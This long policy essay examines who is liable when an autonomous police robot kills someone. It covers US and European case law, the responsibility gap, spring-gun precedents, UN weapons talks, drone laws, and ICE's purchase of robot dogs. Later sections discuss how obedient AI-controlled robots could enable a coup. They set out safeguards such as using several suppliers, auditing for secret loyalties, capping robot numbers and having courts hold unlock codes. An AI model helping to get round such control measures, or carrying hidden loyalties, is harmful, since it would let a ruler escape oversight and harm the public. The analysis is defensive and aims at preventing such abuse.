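| State | Its officials broke a duty, and it has agreed to let people sue it | Governments are immune from many lawsuits |

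A prosecutor would struggle to convict the supervisor or the commander of a serious crime. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or something close to it, and neither man wanted the robot to shoot someone holding a phone. For manslaughter, the prosecutor would usually have to show that one of them ignored a serious risk. A memo warning that the robot mistakes phones for guns at night would strengthen the case against anyone who had read it.

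Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a victim suing a city under federal civil rights law must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not just that its employee did wrong. This might be easier to prove for a killing by a robot than for an officer's mistake, because the robot's threshold for firing is a rule that the department accepted in advance for every machine. The city would reply that a killing caused by a malfunction did not result from its policy.

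The maker might claim protection as a government contractor. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military suppliers that follow the government's precise specifications and warn it of known dangers. It is unclear whether courts would extend this protection to the maker of a robot that a city bought.

The European Court of Human Rights can hold a state responsible for a killing without blaming the person who fired. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), it ruled on the deaths of three IRA members in Gibraltar, shot by British soldiers who honestly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. The court did not fault the soldiers for firing, but it held by 10 votes to 9 that Britain had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation. The family of someone killed by a robot could make the same kind of claim.

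### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem would exist under any country's law. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. A person is responsible only if he knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the user by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

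This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning, because no manual can describe what it will do next. In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. Neither the manufacturer nor the parents chose galloping. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error no longer proves that someone built it badly. Matthias thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

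Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to war by imagining an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. Its programmers can say that they disclosed the risk, or that a machine able to make its own choices will make some they did not foresee. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. A commander who fires artillery accepts that a shell may go astray, but if a machine really chooses its own targets, punishing its commander means punishing him for a decision he did not control. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can make decisions but cannot fully answer for them.

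Sparrow concludes that using these weapons is wrong, because even an enemy is owed someone who can answer for his death, and his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. That principle seems at least as strong for the man in the parking lot, whom the police had a duty to protect. But the patrol robot misread an object, an error more like a stray shell than a decision to bomb prisoners. Sparrow accepts that users can answer for weapons that go astray, so his argument applies less well to this robot than to a much more independent one.

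Control can also be divided among so many people that none has enough of it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent acts on several sets of instructions and on sensor data, and that none of its users, developers or deployers has full control. In the parking lot, the developer's training, the maker's settings, the commander's order and a dark camera image all contributed to the shot.

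### Three replies

Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military can solve Sparrow's problem by sharing responsibility along the chain of command. In a police force, the chief could answer for buying the robot, the commander for sending it to a dark parking lot, and the supervisor for looking away. Civil courts already divide liability in a similar way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that they can also make an employer pay for what an employee did. But everyone in the chain may have acted reasonably, which would leave no blame to share.

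Another option is to name the responsible party in advance. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends copying Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which provides for an "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" to answer for how a car drives itself. A similar law could forbid deploying any armed robot in public until a named body had accepted responsibility for it.

The third holds whoever chose to use the machine responsible. Sinclair proposes strict civil liability for lethal errors by autonomous police robots, so the victim's family would have to prove the error but not carelessness. He quotes a view that those who decide to use such robots should remain accountable "irrespective of the quality of the programming".

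This is the most convincing reply in the phone case. If a force knows that its robots wrongly shoot someone on one call in 1,000, and it sends them on 5,000 calls, it should expect about five wrongful shootings. It has chosen to accept those shootings, even though it cannot know who the victims will be.

Compensation would not settle every question of responsibility. A city could pay the man's family with taxpayers' money without admitting anything. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for auditing harm by AI agents, cites earlier work that divides the responsibility gap into roughly these four parts: who deserves blame, who owes the victim an explanation, who must answer to the public, and who had a duty to prevent the harm.

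### Blame falls on the nearest person

In practice, people usually find someone to blame, often the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, however, protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

Her first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. News coverage focused on human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. American headlines blamed the pilots. Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor, but not yet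 on this plane.

The closest parallel to a police robot is the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software failed to recognize her as a pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (WSIU, 2023).

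Elish chose a few famous accidents, so she cannot show how often this happens, and she writes about public blame more than legal liability. The operators were also partly at fault. Vasquez, for example, was looking down shortly before the crash. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and the blame fell on its software. The public learned of those accidents only after months of investigation, when it was already clear that the manufacturer was at fault.

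After the parking-lot killing, a video of the supervisor looking at the wrong screen could be on the news by morning, while lawyers might need two years to get the developer's test results. A police force that wanted to protect its robot program would have a reason to keep a supervisor who could prevent almost nothing, because he could take the blame. A fair rule would hold him responsible only for what he had the time and information to stop.

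### A legal test written for frightened officers

How American courts would treat police robots is largely untested, The Marshall Project (2022) noted. To bring a Fourth Amendment claim, the man's family would first have to show that the robot "seized" him. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court said that a seizure occurs only when police intentionally apply the means that stop someone. A roadblock counts, but a parked police car that slips its brake and pins a passerby to a wall does not. The city might compare its robot to the runaway car. The family would have the better argument, since police armed the robot to stop people, and the Court said that a seizure can occur even when police stop the wrong person.

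The court would then ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. Courts defer heavily to officers because people make mistakes when they are afraid and must decide quickly. *Policing Police Robots* asks whether robots, which have no such fear, should be allowed to use force in fewer circumstances than officers. A judge who asked what an officer would have believed on seeing the phone would give the robot an allowance meant for frightened people. The judge could instead ask what a machine with no life to lose should have done, and the answer would probably be to wait, unless the man seemed about to shoot someone else.

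Even if the force was unreasonable, the supervisor and the commander could claim qualified immunity, which protects individual officials from paying damages unless earlier law had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Courts usually look for an earlier case with similar facts, and there is no public record of an autonomous police robot killing anyone. The first officials sued over such a killing would therefore have a good chance of winning.

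The city cannot claim this immunity, but the family would still have to prove that the city had a harmful policy. Courts also often look for an individual who violated the victim's rights before they hold a city liable. Rules designed around individual officers could therefore leave the family with nobody to sue under federal civil rights law. Negligence law might help, but it varies by state. The Policing Project suggests that lawmakers remove immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury by an armed robot.

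### The shotgun in the farmhouse

Courts have long dealt with one kind of automatic weapon, the spring gun. In 1967, after ten years of break-ins at an empty Iowa farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney wired a shotgun to a bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it. Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. A jury awarded him $30,000.

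The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) upheld the award and endorsed the rule that an owner may not use a device to inflict deadly force that he could not lawfully inflict in person. Katko survived and his case was civil, but the court also listed homicide cases from other states. In one, a spring gun killed a policeman who had opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now makes it a crime merely to set a spring gun that can cause serious injury.

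Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, considered what the case might mean for security robots. The clearest lesson of the case is that a person does not escape responsibility by being absent when his device fires. A chief who programmed a robot to shoot anyone climbing a warehouse fence would be in much the same position as the Brineys.

The phone case is harder because an officer standing in the parking lot might also have taken the phone for a gun, and a court might have excused him. If the test is what police could lawfully have done in person, they could argue that the same excuse should cover the robot. The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Ceballos* (1974) gives a reason to reject that argument. Don Ceballos had rigged a pistol to his garage door, and it shot a 16-year-old burglar in the face. He argued that he could lawfully have fired if he had been there. The court rejected that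 defense in criminal cases, partly because someone who is present may realize that he does not need to shoot, while such devices are "without mercy or discretion".

A good patrol robot would have some discretion, since it could wait, give a warning or recognize a phone. The more reliably it did so, the less it would resemble a spring gun. The intentions also differ. The Brineys set their gun to hit whoever opened the door, while the police meant their robot to spare people holding phones. A dissenting judge, however, thought the jury should have had to decide whether the Brineys meant to hit anyone. The rule therefore applies well to robots that fire at anyone who crosses a line, and to chiefs who order force that no officer could lawfully use. For a genuine error by a more capable machine, it mainly supports holding the police responsible for sending it.

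### When nobody fears prison

Punishment is also meant to prevent further killings, but when a robot kills by accident, other measures may work better. Convicting one officer might not change how others behave, but engineers who found out why the robot misread the phone could correct every copy. The threat of large damages would also give companies a reason to test their robots properly.

Fear of a trial is one reason people refuse to commit deliberate crimes. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a political rival would be immune. Lawyers dispute this, but O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan point out in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that the team would have a legal duty to refuse whether or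 not the president was immune. They quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check".

A team of robots would not face the threat of punishment. If the president were immune from prosecution, prosecutors would have to look for people in between, such as a technician who loaded the order or an engineer who had removed a safeguard. There might be few of them, and they might not have known what the robots would do.

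The threat of prosecution is a weaker check than it sounds, even on people. A US president can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, though not for state ones, and American prosecutors charge police officers in only a small share of fatal shootings. Soldiers who expect the ruler to stay in power may also expect never to stand trial. But a soldier can't be sure he will escape punishment when he receives the order, and that doubt may make him hesitate.

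As part of their case for law-following AI, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that damages are a poor substitute when the government itself breaks the law, because it has so many immunities. They also think officials should refuse unlawful orders, not carry them out and accept the penalties. Lawmakers could restore some of the deterrent by requiring a senior official to authorize each armed deployment personally and making him criminally liable for an unlawful one. He would need real power to stop the deployment, or he would be blamed for something he could not control.

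### What the robot's records could prove

Harm done by a simple device can be traced to the person who set it. Edward Briney admitted putting up the wire in the farmhouse that ran from the doorknob to the trigger. Investigators cannot read a list of what a neural network has learned, as Matthias observed, so they may be unable to trace its mistakes to anyone in particular.

But his argument is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, and developers usually freeze a model's internal settings before release. If the patrol robot ran such a model, the maker could not claim that it had learned to shoot people with phones after release. Investigators could replay the recorded scene to the same version of the model and change one detail at a time, as in a test for racial bias. If the model held its fire once they removed the caller's report of a gun, they would know that the report mattered,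 and if it still fired, they would examine the model more closely.

They would need the right records. *AUDITA* proposes auditing the harmful event rather than the system, using records to work out what caused it. These would include certificates showing what each agent was authorized to do and by whom. In the parking lot case, they would also need the camera footage, the exact software version, every order and the time each warning appeared on the supervisor's screens.

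A robot that recorded its reasons might provide better evidence than an officer who says afterward that he feared for his life. But a model's written reasons can leave out what drove its decision, so investigators should check them by replaying the scene. Some wrongs might leave little trace. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan warn, for example, that AI tax officials could select political opponents for audits without recording any conscious decision to do so.

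The police would also control the evidence against themselves, and Dallas withheld its video for years. A law could require each robot to send a sealed copy of its records to a court as it works, so that nobody at the department could alter them later. The records could also protect the supervisor. If they showed that his stop button took two seconds to work, a jury would know he could not have saved the man even if he had been watching.

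## Would legal and contractual limits hold?

A law can require a robot to refer orders to a judge, keep its weapon locked or send its records to a court, but a later government can repeal it. A limit helps against deliberate abuse only if the people it restrains cannot quickly remove it, or if others notice in time to stop them. The table gives rough answers for a country whose police already have armed robots.

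| Limit | Who can remove it | How fast | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The government, by withdrawing | Often six months to a year after giving notice | Other governments, immediately |
| Statute | A majority in the legislature | Days to months | The opposition and the press |
| Police policy | The chief or the officials above him | A day | Perhaps nobody, if the policy is secret |
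| Maker's terms | The maker, or a buyer who ignores them | Immediately | The maker, if someone reports it |
| Weapon lock that needs a court's code | Whoever can replace the judges or the lock | Hours to years, depending on the design | The judges |

### The UN talks are about war

Leaving a treaty takes time, but the one under discussion would mostly not apply to police. Governments are discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The convention covers armed conflict, including civil war, but expressly excludes riots and isolated violence. A new rule under it could therefore apply to autonomous robots sent against a rebel army, but not to the same robots sent against a peaceful march in a country at peace.

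On November 21, 2026, the treaty's members agreed in Geneva on a two-year process. A group of government experts will develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the members chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States had proposed working on optional guidelines for five years.

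In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. On the experts' last day of work, Turkey accepted their report only on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia told a later meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how people control its weapons, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

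Published accounts of the November decision do not mention law enforcement. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons governments can prohibit under international humanitarian law, the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that at the experts' talks in September, states including Russia and the United States had already got the scope narrowed from all international law to the law of war alone. They also got references to design and development removed. A rule that only stopped armies from using a weapon would leave companies free to develop and build the same machine for police.

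In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed banning autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, partly because it feared that police would end up with them. The draft it was commenting on had no such ban, and the ICRC was still asking for one on the day of the Geneva decision.

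Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said a week before the decision that police use of autonomous weapons would always be unlawful, even if the weapons were less-lethal, because machines cannot keep reassessing whether force is necessary (Blick, *Volker Türk*). His view carries weight, but it does not bind governments. The UN General Assembly could take up policing, since its debates are not confined to war. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that 96 countries attended a meeting there on autonomous weapons in May 2025. However, the Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states either.

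Governments can also leave a binding treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all democracies worried about a Russian attack, gave notice that they were leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Each withdrawal took effect six months later, which is long enough for a domestic opposition to organize, but only if the government gives notice before it uses the weapons.

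### What national laws cover

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, covers policing but exempts systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. If police start using a system that an army bought, the Act applies to it. A government could still claim that its riot robots are a national security system, and a court might take years to reject the claim.

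The Act restricts how police identify people more than how they use force. It bans police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing child or preventing an imminent attack, and police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority. It also lists high-risk police uses of AI, including some assessments of how likely a person is to commit a crime. For these uses, developers and police have extra duties on testing and human oversight, which the EU has moved to postpone. The list does not mention using force, so a robot that released gas at a crowd without trying to identify anyone might avoid both the ban and the extra duties.

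US states have written more specific rules. In 2015 North Dakota became the first state to pass a law that allowed police drones to carry less-lethal weapons, such as Tasers and tear gas. Rick Becker, the legislator behind the bill, had wanted to ban all weapons on police drones, but a police lobbyist persuaded lawmakers to ban only lethal ones. In 2023 Illinois barred police from equipping drones with lethal or nonlethal weapons. Minnesota and Virginia also prohibit armed police drones.

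These laws cover only drones, so they do not stop police from arming a robot dog. They also generally do not bind federal agencies, so a federal agency operating in Chicago would not have to obey the Illinois rule. A 2018 federal law bars anyone from flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorizes it. The president appoints the head of that agency, so the law is a weak limit on a president who wants armed drones.

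Police policies are easier to change than statutes. Requiring elected officials to approve armed robots makes the decision more public, but officials can also reverse it quickly. San Francisco's supervisors switched to a stricter rule on lethal robots in a week, and frightened supervisors could loosen the rules just as fast after a massacre.

### Keeping troops off the streets

Many countries also restrict the use of soldiers at home. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. Congress has authorized it in the Insurrection Act, which gives the president wide discretion. Prosecutors have almost never charged anyone under the 1878 law.

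Recent cases show that courts can enforce such limits, but not always in time. President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles in June 2025, and a judge ruled nearly three months later that they had broken the 1878 law. An appeals court then put the judge's ruling on hold. In Chicago, a judge blocked a similar deployment within days, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued.

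The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 applies to the armed forces but not to civilian agencies. This mattered less when any force large enough to occupy a city needed thousands of recruits. A civilian agency with a few hundred staff and 5,000 armed robots could do much of what the law tries to keep soldiers from doing. To preserve the old limit, lawmakers would have to define it by how much force an agency can use, regardless of who owns the machines.

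President Yoon Suk Yeol tested South Korea's legal limits on December 3, 2024, when he declared martial law late in the evening and sent soldiers to parliament. The constitution lets parliament cancel martial law by majority vote. Lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them voted unanimously to cancel it. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag people out, which the soldiers did not do. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

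The legal limit worked, but it depended on people being slow to break it. Robots that obeyed Yoon might have sealed the parliament building within minutes. A law that gives parliament the power to stop a president is much weaker if his robots can keep parliament from meeting.

### ICE's robot dogs

Manufacturers can also set limits through terms that forbid customers to arm their products. In 2026 ICE, the US immigration agency, bought Spot robot dogs from Boston Dynamics, which raised the question of how much reassurance such terms provide.

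ICE first published a plan to spend $1 million to $2 million on the robots. It then committed $1.3 million to Radeco, a Connecticut company, for four robots and their accessories within six months, according to contracting records described by Scripps News. The package includes cameras, radiation and toxic-gas sensors, and a five-foot arm. ICE listed illicit tunnels at the southwest border among the places the robots would inspect. It also wanted to use the arm to see on top of closets and bunk beds, which suggests it might send the robots into places where people live.

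None of these uses involves a weapon. A spokesperson told FedScoop (*ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*) that the robots would not replace officers or their judgment. Boston Dynamics said its terms prohibit any attempt to arm its robots. It told Scripps that the terms also forbid "harm or intimidation", and said it was false that the robots would support detentions or deportations. But when asked about the purchase, ICE said it wanted officers to have the tools to arrest and remove people safely. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, feared that the robots would increasingly appear at protests.

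Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was not reassured by Boston Dynamics' promise. He imagined ICE agents using the robot dogs to corral migrants. The agent with the controller and the settings on the government's network would determine what happened, he argued, and lawsuits or public pressure could come only later. Boston Dynamics could not intervene during the incident, so the value of its ban "collapses almost entirely at the moment of an actual field abuse".

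In 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on Spot, Boston Dynamics' robot dog, and let people on the internet control it. The event went ahead despite the company's public objections. Boston Dynamics promises "appropriate measures" against misuse, but NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* reports that the company did not answer questions about what happens when a buyer breaks its terms.

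The terms can do more before an abuse happens than after. An agency that wanted 500 armed robots would need weapon mounts, training, spare parts and software. If the maker refused to provide them, the agency would have to find another supplier or do the work itself. This would slow down a government building a fleet, but it would not stop officers from improvising one weapon, as they did in Dallas. Boston Dynamics also requires US police users to publish a policy on Spot before they use it, so journalists and courts can compare what officers did with what the agency promised.

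A maker could go further and build in a remote shutdown. That would answer Eddington's objection if the company learned of the abuse within minutes and was willing to act, but it would also give the company, and anyone who broke into its system, power over the police during an emergency. Few governments would accept this, given how the Pentagon responded when Anthropic would not drop two restrictions.

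Makers can also change their minds, as Skydio did about letting the military arm its drones. In Eddington's example, an agent could still decide not to chase the migrants. If an autonomous robot selected whom to corral, there would be no operator who could refuse, and the people it targeted could only sue afterward.

### Dividing control of the machines

Davidson and colleagues described how obedient machines could carry out a coup. To make it hard for anyone to misuse all of the machines, they want governments to buy military AI systems from several suppliers, keep any one person from directing enough of them to stage a coup, and audit them for secret loyalties. They also want the legislature to have its own technical experts. They were writing mainly about armies, but a national police force could adopt the same rules.

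**Several suppliers.** In the earlier example, a model has a 20% chance of refusing to fire on a crowd, and all its copies refuse together. If three suppliers each provide a third of the fleet and their models' refusals are independent, the chance that at least one model refuses is about 49%, but the chance that two or more refuse is about 10%. Splitting the fleet therefore protects the crowd better than using a single supplier if losing a third of the robots would stop the crackdown, but worse if the ruler could manage with two-thirds.

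A head of government might also send only the most obedient third of the robots, as Iran's rulers relied on the Revolutionary Guards. A law could require every large operation to use robots from all three suppliers. This would also help in an ordinary emergency, since one faulty update could not disable every robot. But the models might not be independent if the suppliers had trained them on similar data, and a head of government might have his technicians load one supplier's model onto all the robots.

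**The law could bar any commander from controlling enough robots for a coup.** Since a handful of soldiers can stage a coup, the limit for each commander might have to be very low. The United States already divides control of its police among roughly 18,000 agencies. If several stations were attacked at once, commanders would need to pool their robots. The law could allow this with a second authority's consent and have the arrangement expire after 24 hours.

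A head of government could still appoint 20 loyal commanders and tell them to act together, but recruiting them would take time, and any of them might warn others. This safeguard would fail if all the robots took orders through one computer system, because an administrator could reassign the robots without asking the commanders.

**A cap on numbers** is the limit outsiders can check most easily, because they can count robots without access to the software. A country with 100 armed robots could send several to a siege but could not use them to occupy its towns for months. The drawback is that fewer robots would be available to respond to a very large attack, so officers would have to take more risks themselves. A ruler could also get around the cap by arming drones the police already owned, so a useful cap would have to cover weapon mounts and ammunition made for robots, and inspectors would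 need to look for hidden stores of both.

Requiring approval from two officials provides little protection if both answer to the same minister. A court with its own code for unlocking the weapons would provide more, but police facing a gunman could not wait for a judge. In urgent cases, the EU's rule on live face recognition lets police start first and ask for approval within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop and delete the results. A court cannot undo a shooting, so an exception for armed robots should be narrower. It could let police use the robots without prior approval against one person who was about to kill, but never against a gathering.

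Lawmakers often make exceptions for police even in ordinary times. When a high-risk AI system identifies someone at a distance, the AI Act generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police if they consider it disproportionate. A president who wanted to abolish the court's code might also replace the judges, or have technicians remove the lock and say it was broken.

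**Audits and oversight outside the executive.** Regular audits are more likely to catch gradual tampering than to catch a sudden seizure of power, and they need auditors the ruler cannot dismiss. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, in one night. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice, but he did not. In September a judge ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

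Auditors appointed by the legislature would be harder to remove. They could also issue a monthly code that the weapons need to keep working. A ruler who shut the auditors out would have to break this lock within a month or lose the use of the weapons. However, a technical fault could disarm the robots while police were rescuing hostages, and an opposition that controlled the legislature could withhold the code to damage a lawful government.

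A determined ruler with a loyal majority could eventually remove any of these safeguards. They are still useful if they delay him long enough for people to respond, which took two and a half hours in South Korea.

### Banning the machines themselves

Some opponents go further and argue that the only limit that would survive a change of government is a ban on owning armed robots. They reason that a government that promises to use the robots only in sieges still leaves them to its successor, which may need only new orders and a software update to use them for other purposes.

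The new government could repeal a ban, so legally it is no more permanent than the other limits. But after repeal, the government would still have to buy the robots, train people to maintain them and connect them to a command system. Even ICE's order for four unarmed robots allowed six months for the purchase. Judges, journalists and the police would have time to notice the preparations, and the ruler would still depend on human officers in the meantime.

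Cheap drones weaken this argument. Factories can make small drones by the thousand, and a ruler might buy enough to terrorize one city in a few weeks. If the police already had a large unarmed fleet, he might need only weapon mounts and software. A ban on arming robots would therefore delay him less if it allowed large unarmed fleets. But banning those fleets too would deprive the police of drones that find missing people and make some confrontations safer. A reasonable compromise would be to ban stocks of weapon mounts and software that selects people as targets, so that the police could keep the useful machines but a later government would have to build the dangerous parts.

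The usual argument against a ban is that rivals and criminals will have armed robots anyway. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, who favors binding rules, told the California public broadcaster KPBS that even individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. Criminals already use simpler armed drones. In October 2025, police in Rio de Janeiro said a gang had dropped grenades on them from drones during a raid in which about 120 people died.

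Türk concludes the opposite, arguing in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* that banning the development or deployment of weapons that target people would be the most effective way to limit their spread. This is plausible for advanced systems, which gangs would probably have to buy or steal from those who make them for states. It is less plausible for a hobby drone with free software and a grenade, because a ban could not keep that out of every criminal's hands.

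But police can fight a gang's drones with jammers and other machines that never target people. A ban would hinder police most where a gang used drones to defend a building. They could still use a remote-operated robot there if the ban covered only autonomous ones. If the ban covered all armed robots, police might have to ask the army for help.

A ban on police robots may not protect protesters if the army has robots of its own. When rival states field combat robots, a country has a reason to give them to its soldiers, though not to its riot police. Governments have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995, but autonomous drones are far more useful in war than those lasers were, and many governments will want to keep them. A ruler could then leave the police ban in force and use the army's robots against protesters, unless the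 rules on using troops at home also covered robots and someone outside his control could enforce them.
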